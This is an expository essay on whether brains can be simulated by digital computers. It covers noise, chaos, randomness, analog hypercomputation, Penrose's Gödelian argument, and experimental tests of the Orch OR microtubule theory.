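The sceptic can add that we had no particular reason to expect physics to be computable. Turing's machine is an idealised human calculator, so it would be "a remarkable fact" if no physical system could compute more than it can, as Duwell remarks in *Physics and Computation*. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* calls even the idea that nature follows complete rules which people can discover a "dogma of physics".

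No one has found a barrier in known physics to simulating the matter of a brain. How strongly this suggests that simulation is possible depends on how hard people have looked and on what other support the claim has. Physicists have searched thoroughly for new particles and forces, but hardly at all for new laws that operate only in conscious brains. They also have a well-tested equation and a method for calculating its consequences. Hilbert and Ackermann had no such method when they posed the decision problem.

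Carroll accepts that an airtight proof is impossible, but argues that anyone who thinks something beyond the Core Theory is at work should specify how its equation needs to change. That is a fair demand of someone who claims the equation needs to change, but not of a sceptic who merely withholds judgement. Such a sceptic can point out that nobody has compared the equation's predictions with the behaviour of a whole brain. No ordinary computer could calculate those predictions in full, so physicists must extrapolate from atoms, molecules and other systems small or simple enough to test.

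## Continuous quantities, chaos and chance in the nervous system

Someone who accepts all of this physics can still doubt that a digital computer could simulate it. A neuron's voltage varies smoothly, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. If the brain is chaotic, the missing digits may soon affect the simulation's results. And if some events in a brain are random, a Turing machine cannot reproduce them exactly.

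### Rounding a smooth quantity

In 1950, Turing conceded that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", and that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a neuron could make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. He responded with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine of the time that worked with continuously varying quantities and could type out its results. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what such a machine will type when asked for the value of π, but it can pick from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who sees only the typed answers will find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

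That was enough for Turing, who was discussing a test by typed questions, but it leaves open whether a computer could match what happens inside a continuous machine. Sandberg and Bostrom address this by comparing the rounding error with the noise already present in the brain. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so a value stored with *M* bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M), or roughly 6*M*, decibels. Recordings of the electric field around neurons commonly show background noise of tens of microvolts. Sixteen bits would divide a range of 100 millivolts, about the height of a spike, into steps of 1.5 microvolts. The differences lost in rounding would be much smaller than those the noise already blurs.

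Small rounding errors can still add up if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a program always rounds a voltage down, by up to 1.5 microvolts every millisecond. If the cell's membrane leaks 5% of its charge each millisecond, the total error never exceeds 30 microvolts, which is tiny compared with the 15-millivolt rise the cell needs to spike. But the strength of a synapse may not decay at all, and if it were also rounded down every millisecond, it would accumulate 86 million errors in a day. The programmer would have to store slowly changing quantities with more digits, or round up or down at random.

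### Networks that use every digit

Rounding would be a more serious problem if the brain used all the digits. Piccinini (2006) points out in a blog post, *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, that almost every number in a continuous range is uncomputable. If position is continuous, even an object moving across a table generally goes from one uncomputable position to another. He doubts that this refutes the physical Church–Turing thesis, because a quantity matters to computation only if an observer can use it. A simpler reply for simulation is that a neuron's starting voltage is data, so the programmer has to supply enough of its digits, and the computer never has to work out the rest.

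Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, showed what networks of simple units could compute if every digit of their values could affect the result. Each unit holds a value between 0 and 1. At each step, it adds up the values of the other units and the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, then adds a constant. The total becomes the unit's new value, except that totals below 0 are set to 0 and totals above 1 are set to 1. If every weight is a fraction such as 3/7, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. When the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can, including the halting problem.

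The extra power comes from answers already stored in the weights. The digits of a single real number can encode the answer to every halting question, and a network can extract these answers one by one by repeatedly multiplying the number by ten and removing the leading digit. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction uses about 1,000 units and a single weight whose digits describe an endless list of logic circuits, one for each input length.

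Nobody could measure or build such a weight. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, replies that the planets move according to the exact values of the gravitational constant and their masses, whether or not anyone can measure them. This is a fair answer to the complaint about measurement, but Siegelmann also reports that the number of bits that affect the result grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At one step per millisecond, an 80-year life contains about 2.5 trillion steps. If a brain were a network of this kind, a computer that stored each weight to some fixed multiple of 2.5 trillion bits could reproduce the brain's activity over its whole life. Such a network can compute more than a Turing machine only when it has to handle inputs of unlimited length.

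Gandy, who had left continuous machines out of his 1980 proof, later questioned whether anyone could build one to solve the halting problem. *Practical Intractability* (Nayebi, 2012) summarises Gandy's unpublished argument. Gandy claimed that an engineer could design a machine to correctly answer the halting question for the first *J* programs only by already knowing a limit on how long those programs can run before they halt. With that limit, an ordinary computer could answer the same questions by running each program until the limit and checking whether it had stopped. Gandy offered this as a challenge to other theorists. It concerns machines that people design, so it does not rule out a natural system that can solve the halting problem.

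### What noise does to the extra power

Noise gives a better reason to doubt that brains have this power. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces these networks to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can tell whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s, but not whether it contains equally many 0s and 1s. The theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, and it holds even with unlimited time and any real numbers as weights. It assumes that the noise satisfies a mild smoothness condition and that the network's probability of being right must exceed one half by some fixed margin.

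With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the networks are weaker still. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that they cannot reliably report whether a long string began with a 0. At every step there is at least a small chance, *c*, that the noise wipes out the effect of everything that came before. So if two copies of a network see different first symbols, their chances of giving a particular answer differ by at most (1 − *c*)^r after *r* steps. To be right 75% of the time, the network needs a difference of at least 0.5. If *c* is 0.01, the difference is below that after 69 steps.

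People could remember their childhoods even if their brains were noisy networks. In a large network, *c* can be extraordinarily small, because noise would have to disturb nearly all the units at once, and the forgetting could then take far longer than a lifetime. A Turing machine can imitate any finite automaton, which is what matters for simulation.

Siegelmann accepts that continuous noise can remove the extra power. Siegelmann and Sontag had also allowed that their work might be irrelevant to human thought, "because neurons are often taken to be low-precision devices", although they suggested that the imprecision might come from how observers interact with a neuron. Heat jostles every ion in a cell, so brains very probably do have the kind of noise that removes the extra power.

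Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that a brain emulation would need analog hardware. Shores cites research in which analog noise helped artificial networks learn, because slight errors led them to try new connections. If noise helps the brain learn, a simulation should include it, but a digital program can add random disturbances in steps as fine as the programmer likes. Shores does not show that a network could benefit from the remaining differences between digital and analog noise.

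### A wave with an uncomputable height

Pour-El and Richards's 1981 result, mentioned earlier, needs no special weights, because it concerns the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions. A simplified version shows how it works. Take a wave that starts at rest and whose starting height, *f*, depends only on the distance from a central point. If the wave travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its height at the centre after one unit of time is

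u = f(1) + f′(1),

which is the starting height at distance 1 plus the starting slope there.

The starting wave is a sum of ripples, one for each program *n* that halts. Each ripple crosses zero at distance 1 with a slope of 4^-n. If the program halts after *k* steps, its ripple is narrow enough that its height is at most 4^-n × 2^-k. A computer can calculate the starting height anywhere to any accuracy, because programs that have not halted after many steps can add only tiny ripples. The slope at distance 1, however, is the sum of 4^-n over all the programs that ever halt. In base 4, its *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not. No Turing machine can compute that number, so none can compute the wave's height at the centre.

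Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?* (2002). They proved that a Turing machine can compute the later wave if it receives the starting slopes, as well as the starting heights, to whatever precision it needs. The uncomputable number was therefore already in the starting slopes. They also argued that such waves probably would not help anyone build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine, because an engineer would have to make ripples of unlimited fineness, which is impossible in a material made of atoms.

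Another reason the example has little bearing on neurons is that voltage spreads along a nerve fibre much as heat spreads along a metal bar, smoothing ripples out instead of focusing them. Pour-El and Richards found that the heat equation, unlike the wave equation, always gives a computable result from a computable start.

### How fast small errors grow

Noise blurs the far digits of a voltage, but it does not make them harmless. Turing gave an example of how much a tiny difference can matter: moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Systems like this are chaotic. While an error in a chaotic system is small, it typically grows by a constant factor in each unit of time:

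error at time t = starting error × e^(t/τ).

The characteristic time *τ* is how long the error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. An initial error of one part in 10^12 makes the prediction no better than a guess when e^(t/τ) reaches 10^12, which takes ln(10^12), or about 28, characteristic times. One more correct digit in the initial state adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, characteristic times.

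| Accuracy of the starting state | Characteristic times until the error reaches full size |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 10^6 | 13.8 |
| 1 part in 10^12 | 27.6 |
| 1 part in 10^13 | 29.9 |
| 1 part in 10^24 | 55.3 |

If the characteristic time of a brain were 10 milliseconds, twelve correct digits would allow an accurate prediction for about a quarter of a second. Predicting a whole day would require about 3.8 million digits for every number in the brain's state. A computer with unlimited memory could store that many digits, but nobody could measure a brain so precisely. Even with those digits, the programmer would need a record of the new disturbances that reach a real brain at every moment.

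Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain is chaotic, because a system of just three neurons can be chaotic. The best-known measurement comes from Michael London and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*. They recorded the voltage inside single neurons of living rats, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. When they recorded simultaneously from inside one cell and outside its neighbours, they found that a single added spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

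If each of the 28 extra spikes triggered 28 more, and each of those did the same, there would be nearly 22,000 extra spikes after three rounds. Inhibitory neurons must keep the total under control, because a brain does not have a seizure every time a cell fires an extra spike. But the extra spike will soon change which cells fire and when. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, regardless of what the rat's whiskers are touching.

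These disturbances make it hard to predict every spike in a brain. They are less of a problem for simulation, because the rat's cortex works in spite of them, so most of what it does cannot depend on the exact time of each spike. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire. Sandberg and Bostrom cite one exception, an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed.

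### One possible future among many

A simulation of a chaotic system can reproduce the system's general behavior even if it fails to predict its exact future. A simple example is the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Errors roughly double at each step, so two runs that start a millionth apart no longer resemble each other after about 20 steps. Yet in almost every long run, about half the values are above 0.5. Someone who knew the starting number to six digits could not predict the hundredth value, but could predict how often values would fall in any given range.

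If heat had nudged a few ions in a person's brain differently this morning, their neurons would by now be firing in a different pattern, but they would have the same memories and much the same habits. A small error in a simulation likewise sends it down a path that the original brain might have taken.

This defence works better for errors in the state than for errors in the update rule, because an error in the rule recurs at every step. For some chaotic systems, mathematicians can prove that a run with small errors always stays close to some exact run from a slightly different start, but nobody has proved this for brains. Near a tipping point, such as the onset of a seizure, a small error in the strength of inhibition could produce activity that the original brain never would.

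### Dice for a deterministic machine

If the brain's future depends partly on chance, even perfect knowledge of its starting state and the rule it follows would not allow an exact prediction. Eddington raised this objection, and he was right that nobody could predict a particular random event, because the laws of quantum mechanics fix only probabilities. A Turing machine also cannot generate a truly random sequence because, as Nayebi explains, following Church, a sequence is not random if a computable rule gives each of its digits.

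A Turing machine can still calculate the probabilities without random numbers. Suppose a synapse releases its transmitter with probability 0.3 each time a spike arrives. Over three spikes, the chances of zero, one, two and three releases are 34.3%, 44.1%, 18.9% and 2.7%. Simulating a single history, as Feynman's method does, requires a source of random numbers. Turing described a computer with such a source in his 1950 paper. It had an instruction to throw a die and store the result.

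Nayebi cites a classic theorem by de Leeuw and colleagues that a computer with a source of randomness can't compute anything a deterministic one can't, as long as the probabilities are computable. Siegelmann points out that a coin with an uncomputable probability of landing heads would be different, because the digits of that probability could contain answers that no Turing machine can find. But a finite number of tosses reveals only a few of those digits. If a simulation used a probability correct to twelve decimal places, it would take on the order of 10^24 tosses to detect the error.

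Most programs use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed rule but look random. For example, start with 0 and repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The results are 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and 0, after which the sequence repeats. This is a poor generator, because odd and even numbers alternate. A common modern generator, the Mersenne Twister, takes 2^19,937 − 1 steps to repeat. A quadrillion synapses that each used ten random numbers a second for a century would need only about 2^85 numbers. Turing suggested using the digits of π, and noted that an observer could not normally tell this from real chance.

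The brain appears to use some of its noise. A sensory cell may receive a rhythmic signal that is too weak to make it spike. Random disturbances occasionally push the cell over its threshold, mostly at the peaks of the signal, so its spikes follow the rhythm. Researchers have found this effect, called stochastic resonance, in touch-sensitive cells. Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to work equally well with pseudo-random noise that takes long enough to repeat. If it did not, engineers could attach a device to the computer that generates random numbers from quantum events.

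Shores doubts that this is enough, because neural noise may be "wild". In wild noise, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and each event affects later ones. This is a good objection to a program that uses only independent, bell-curve noise, but a program can also generate wild noise. If a computer picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculates 1/√*u*, the result is above 10 about once in a hundred tries and above 1,000 about once in a million, and its variance is infinite. To produce lasting effects, the program can add together many fluctuations that fade at different speeds.

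Eddington also suggested that the mind might change the odds for large groups of atoms. A simulation that used the standard odds would then be wrong, however good its random numbers were. Sandberg and Bostrom say that hidden patterns in the brain's noise, or a free will that physical laws do not determine, would pose a similar problem. Current observations do not clearly rule these out, but there is no evidence for them.

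### Errors smaller than the brain's own noise

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that no simulation of a chaotic system can meet their strict definition for long. They suggest a looser standard, under which errors in the model and its settings only have to be smaller than the brain's natural noise. In practice, nobody could then tell the simulation from a path the original brain might have taken. This extends Turing's answer about the differential analyser, which concerned only the machine's typed answers, to the machine's internal workings.

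| Target | Is an error below the noise level enough? |
|---|---|
| Sleep, waking and other typical brain activity (level 3) | Yes |
| The full range of human behaviour and learning (level 4) | Yes |
| One person's memories, skills and character (level 5) | Yes, if the starting data include them, though the copy's later life will differ |
| How likely a person is to accept a particular offer | Yes |
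| Every spike in a person's brain over the next minute | No |
| What a person will decide on a certain day next year | Only if nearly all of that person's possible futures contain the same decision |

Shores uses a slot machine to illustrate the choice of what a simulation should reproduce. A copy that always produced the same results as the original would make the original predictable, whereas a copy with its own unpredictable results would keep the feature that makes it a slot machine. Shores worries that the second kind of copy of a person might gradually become somebody else. But the original person could have turned out differently too, so the worry is about whether the copy is the same person, not whether the simulation is accurate.

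The softer standard is harder to test than the strict one. Researchers cannot return a living brain to an earlier state to see what else it might have done. They can repeat a stimulus and measure how much the responses vary, but some of that variation comes from changes in attention, tiredness and learning. If they counted all of it as noise, they would set the limit too high and might accept a simulation that leaves out something the brain uses.

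## Proposals that the brain depends on uncomputable physics

Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain's operations and denies only that this would produce a mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that physical action in the brain produces awareness but "cannot even be properly simulated computationally" (quoted in Chalmers 1995, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*). If Penrose is right, no Turing machine can calculate what the laws of physics imply for a brain.

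Penrose developed this case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed, sound set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.
2. Mathematicians can see truths that lie beyond any such set of rules.
3. Mathematical understanding is therefore not a computation.
4. Understanding comes from the brain, so some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. The best candidate is the collapse of quantum states under the influence of gravity.
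5. This collapse takes place in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells.

### A truth that a set of rules cannot prove

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and precise enough for a machine to follow cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. Penrose works mainly with statements of the form "this program will never stop", so a variant of the halting-problem argument is enough to show how the theorem works.

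Let F be a set of rules for proving that programs run forever, and suppose that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Suppose also that every program has a number. Let K be a program that takes a number *n* and uses F to search for a proof that program *n* never stops when given *n*. K stops if it finds a proof and otherwise keeps searching. Let *k* be K's own number. When given *k*, K searches for a proof that K never stops when given *k*. If it found one, it would stop, and F would have proved something false. This cannot happen, because F is sound. So K never stops when given *k*, and F cannot prove that it never stops.

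Anyone who knows that F is sound has now learned a truth that F cannot prove. Adding this truth to F gives a stronger system, but the same argument produces another truth that the stronger system cannot prove. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) recalls hearing about the theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53 and deciding that human understanding must be "something beyond computation".

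The argument applies only to rules that we can know to be sound, so Penrose concludes only that mathematicians do not discover truths by following a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers agrees but considers this conclusion harmless to the view that the brain is computable. If a sound system as complicated as a brain produced our mathematical judgements, we would expect to be unable to tell that it was sound.

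Penrose answers that any such system would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that mathematicians could hardly rely on rules they would find dubious if they saw them. Chalmers points out that a program simulating a whole brain would instead take in a statement, calculate the activity of many neurons and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that accept the same statements, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain.

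Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced an algorithm of this kind. It would have to answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and being able to answer them made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution instead favoured a general ability to understand. That is plausible, but such an ability might also be computational, so its evolution does not count against the idea that the brain follows an algorithm.

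### Whether mathematicians can know that they are consistent

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much stronger. Suppose that F captures all the methods of proof available to human mathematicians ("I am F" for short). A mathematician who assumes this can reason that F must be sound, because human methods of proof are sound. The larger system F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F", must be sound too. So F′ has a true Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. But the mathematician has just worked out that this sentence is true, using only F and the assumption "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F.

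Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from a different assumption, that we know with certainty that our own reasoning is consistent. He adapts a result by the logician Löb, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G", which logicians can construct with ordinary arithmetic. A reasoner who is certain of being consistent can argue as follows:

- If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it.
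- But G says that I do not believe it, so I would believe a contradiction.
- I am consistent, so I do not believe G.
- That is exactly what G says, so G is true.

The reasoner now believes G and has become inconsistent. None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a computer, so Chalmers concludes that we should give up the assumption that the reasoner can be certain of its own consistency. In his view, we may be sound, but we cannot know this "unassailably".

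Penrose responds by limiting what the reasoner may assert. He imagines a system that makes only correct claims, all of them about whether programs run forever. This system can trust its own claims without contradiction, because G is not a claim of that kind. He says his own argument used only such claims, so Chalmers's paradox does not affect it.

This reply shows that self-trust is not always contradictory, but it does not show that mathematicians have the self-knowledge the argument requires. Penrose's imaginary system can safely trust itself because he defined it as always right, whereas people have to judge their methods by using them and can misjudge them. The logician Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets, for example, turned out to be inconsistent. Like a careful mathematician, a program could have good evidence that its methods were sound but no proof.

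Turing apparently thought that the Gödel argument fails because humans make mistakes. Penrose regards mistakes like Frege's as correctable and says that his argument concerns what mathematicians can see in principle. But a brain simulation has to reproduce an actual mathematician, who makes mistakes and dies after a finite number of proofs. Penrose asks how a purely computational creature could even approach an ideal that is beyond computation. One answer is that a program can prove more and more of the truths of arithmetic without ever proving them all.

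Penrose accepts that an argument similar to his own applies to Turing's O-machines, which can answer halting questions, and to a very long hierarchy of more powerful machines, each of which can answer halting questions about the machines below it. By this reasoning, even a brain process that solved the halting problem would not be enough to explain understanding. Penrose takes this to show how mysterious understanding is, but a sceptic might suspect that the reasoning would count against almost any exactly specified process, computable or not.

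### Why quantum mechanics alone would not be enough

Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide the uncomputable process that Penrose needs. A computer can calculate to any chosen accuracy how a quantum state changes, though doing so for a whole brain would take an enormous amount of computation, and it can use random numbers to choose measurement results. Quantum effects in neurons would therefore not by themselves make the brain uncomputable, even if they were large and essential to thought.

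Penrose looks for the missing process where he thinks quantum mechanics is incomplete. According to the Schrödinger equation, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, and anything that interacts with it should join the superposition. Yet a measurement always finds the particle in one place. Textbooks add a separate rule under which the state "collapses" to a single result. Penrose thinks that this rule and the equation are inconsistent, and that collapse is a real physical event that happens whether or not anyone is observing. He calls this event objective reduction.

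Gravity is supposed to cause it. In Einstein's theory, mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places would produce a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same estimate of its lifetime by another route. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

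τ = ħ/E, where E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′.

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and *δρ* is the difference in mass density between the two arrangements at each point. *E* is larger, and the state collapses sooner, when more mass is in different places in the two arrangements and when that mass is more concentrated. Unlike a cat, a single electron could stay in a superposition almost indefinitely.

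This formula estimates when a collapse happens, but Penrose places the uncomputable element in which of the possible states results. He has no equation for this outcome and describes his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable as "admittedly far from conclusive". In Diósi's theory, the outcome is random. If Diósi is right, a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate gravity-related collapse. An experiment that confirmed such collapse would therefore not prove the main claim.

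### Microtubules in a warm brain

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), Hameroff was already interested in microtubules when *The Emperor's New Mind* proposed that quantum physics might be necessary to explain consciousness. In the 1990s Penrose and Hameroff combined their ideas in a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

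According to the theory, many tubulin molecules enter a joint superposition of different shapes. Gravity makes the superposition collapse into one pattern of shapes, which changes the strength of synapses. Penrose expected each collapse to extend over at least thousands of neurons. The superposition has to last until gravity ends it, but in a warm, wet brain, contact with surrounding molecules may destroy it first, an effect called decoherence.

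Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long superpositions in the brain could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have all these ions on both sides at once. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion reveals where an ion is, which destroys the superposition. A superposition of one ion would last about 10^-14 seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner, after 10^-20 seconds.

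Tegmark considered a moving kink in the pattern of electric charge along a microtubule, with a total charge of about 1,000 electrons. He calculated that the electrical influence of the nearest ion alone would destroy a superposition of two kink positions in 10^-13 seconds. Neural activity and thought take roughly 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, which is at least ten orders of magnitude longer. Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum system would not help, because it would lose coherence as soon as it communicated with ordinary neurons.

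Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, and say that Orch OR never required it. They object that Tegmark's kinks are not part of the theory either, since Orch OR concerns the shapes of individual proteins. They recalculated the decay time with three changes:

- The two positions in the superposition are only about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, about 10^-15 metres. Tegmark had assumed at least 24 nanometres.
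- Tubulin interacts with nearby ions mainly through its uneven distribution of charge, and not as a single large charge.
- The surrounding water weakens electric forces by a factor of at least ten.

These changes give a time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin and ordered layers of water could shield bundles of microtubules and extend the time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. The gel would later turn back into liquid so that the microtubules could communicate with the rest of the cell. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives two more estimates, which differ by a factor of ten million depending on how the microtubule interacts with its surroundings.

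| Source | What is in superposition | Estimated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 s |
| Tegmark | A kink in two places on a microtubule | 10^-13 s |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule states, two models of the interaction | 10^-16 s and 10^-9 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin shapes, unshielded | 10^-5 to 10^-4 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin shapes, shielded by gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 s |

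Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark tested a different model. They also noticed that his formula implausibly predicts faster decay of superpositions at lower temperatures, although he applied it only at body temperature. But their longer decoherence times come mostly from assuming a tiny separation, which alone lengthens the estimate about ten million times. That separation, 10^-15 metres, is about a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom, so the theory needs a mechanism by which such a small difference could affect a synapse. The shielding is a further assumption. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still lists coherence in a warm, noisy brain as a key challenge for the theory.

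If Tegmark is right, a programmer can leave out large-scale superpositions when simulating neurons, which would save a vast amount of computation. If Hagan and colleagues are right, the programmer may have to include some of them. In both cases, the update rule would be computable unless the selection at collapse is uncomputable.

### The search for radiation from collapse

Nobody has yet put a large enough object into a superposition to see whether gravity makes it collapse. Physicists have proposed doing this with a tiny mirror, but isolating it from heat and other disturbances is very difficult. Diósi's version of the theory also makes a prediction that is easier to test. Random collapses should constantly jostle all matter, causing charged particles to emit faint radiation.

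Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They collected data for about 62 days with a germanium detector inside copper and lead shielding. In the energy range they analysed, 1.0 to 3.8 million electronvolts, the detector recorded 576 events, compared with 506 predicted by a simulation of known background radiation. The team did not consider the excess convincing evidence of collapse, and used it to set an upper limit on the radiation.

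The amount of radiation depends on a length, *R*₀, which measures how widely the theory spreads out the mass of each particle. Some spreading is necessary, because a mass concentrated at a single point would make *E* infinite and the collapse instantaneous. Penrose suggested using the actual quantum spread of an atomic nucleus, which is about 5 picometres (trillionths of a metre) in the cooled germanium. Curceanu and colleagues report that the expected number of events is about 1.8 × 10^-29 m³ divided by *R*₀³. For 5 picometres, that is roughly 140,000 events, hundreds of times more than the detector recorded. To be consistent with the data, *R*₀ must be at least 54 picometres.

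The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, later raised this limit to about 87 picometres. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has since raised it to 450 picometres.

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, caution that the experiments rule out only Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's choice of *R*₀. Diósi's equations could still be correct with a larger *R*₀, or with a modified kind of noise that produces less high-energy radiation. Penrose's formula for the lifetime predicts no radiation, so the experiments did not test it.

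If Diósi's equations are correct, the limits are still a problem for the microtubule proposal. Hagan and colleagues cite a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulins, but the calculation treats each nucleus as a compact lump of mass. Spreading that mass over at least 450 picometres would make the collapse much slower, giving the surroundings more time to destroy the superposition first. Supporters of Orch OR can avoid this problem by rejecting Diósi's equations, but they would then need other equations, which Penrose has not supplied.

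### Anaesthetics as a test

Supporters of Orch OR have also looked for evidence in anaesthesia, because anaesthetics remove consciousness but leave many other brain functions intact. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* notes that stronger anaesthetics tend to dissolve better in oil, and that tubulin contains oily pockets where they could bind. If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

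Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They injected male rats with 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising drug that reaches the brain, or with the same liquid without the drug. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and the team measured how long they took to stop turning themselves over when placed on their backs. According to *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory, rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after receiving epothilone B than before. This was a large effect, at 1.9 standard deviations.

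The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that another team broadly replicated the result and extended it to other drugs that act on microtubules. Surgery patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy were also slightly resistant to anaesthetics, although these drugs generally reach the brain poorly.

These experiments suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they do not show that this part depends on quantum effects. Microtubules support a neuron's structure and carry materials along its fibres, so stabilising them could change the neuron's response to isoflurane through ordinary chemistry.

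*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, closer to quantum physics, in which a team measured how far energy from absorbed light travels through microtubules in solution. The distance was normally 6.6 nanometres. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively, a drop of 12 to 15%. Even the normal distance is shorter than a single pair of tubulin molecules, about 8 nanometres long, while Orch OR needs coherence across something like a billion tubulins.

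*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes more direct tests, such as measuring quantum coherence in microtubules and checking whether clinical doses of anaesthetics reversibly weaken the collective light emission from groups of tubulin molecules. *Quantum theories of consciousness* adds that how much each drug weakens this emission should match its strength as an anaesthetic, a pattern that researchers have so far found only in computer models. A positive result would be good evidence that quantum effects in microtubules matter for consciousness. It would not be evidence that those effects are uncomputable, and the computer models of tubulin already calculate quantum effects.

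### The 2025 argument from undecidability

A more recent argument uses Gödel's theorem without relying on any particular part of the brain. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the whole universe cannot be a simulation. It assumes that physicists will eventually write the fundamental laws as a finite list of axioms, from which a computer could derive consequences. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements in the theory's language cannot be proved from them.

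Faizal and colleagues think these unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They cite theorems showing that no algorithm can answer certain general questions in physics, such as whether a quantum system of a given kind will settle to a uniform temperature. They therefore add to the laws a "truth predicate", which labels statements as true without using an algorithm, and propose that nature contains something corresponding to it. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave out this part of nature.

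In a short independent comment, *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that being unable to prove something about a system does not prevent a computer from running it. Redden's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A computer can still calculate the next step of any finite pattern, because applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down.

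Redden's reply is correct for the same reason that one computer can simulate another despite the halting problem. It also applies to the theorems about physics, which concern a system's long-run or large-scale behaviour, not its next step. Undecidability would block a simulation only if what happens next in nature depended on the answer to an undecidable question. Redden calls this hypercomputation in nature and finds no evidence for it, but is wrong to suggest that the Church–Turing thesis rules it out.

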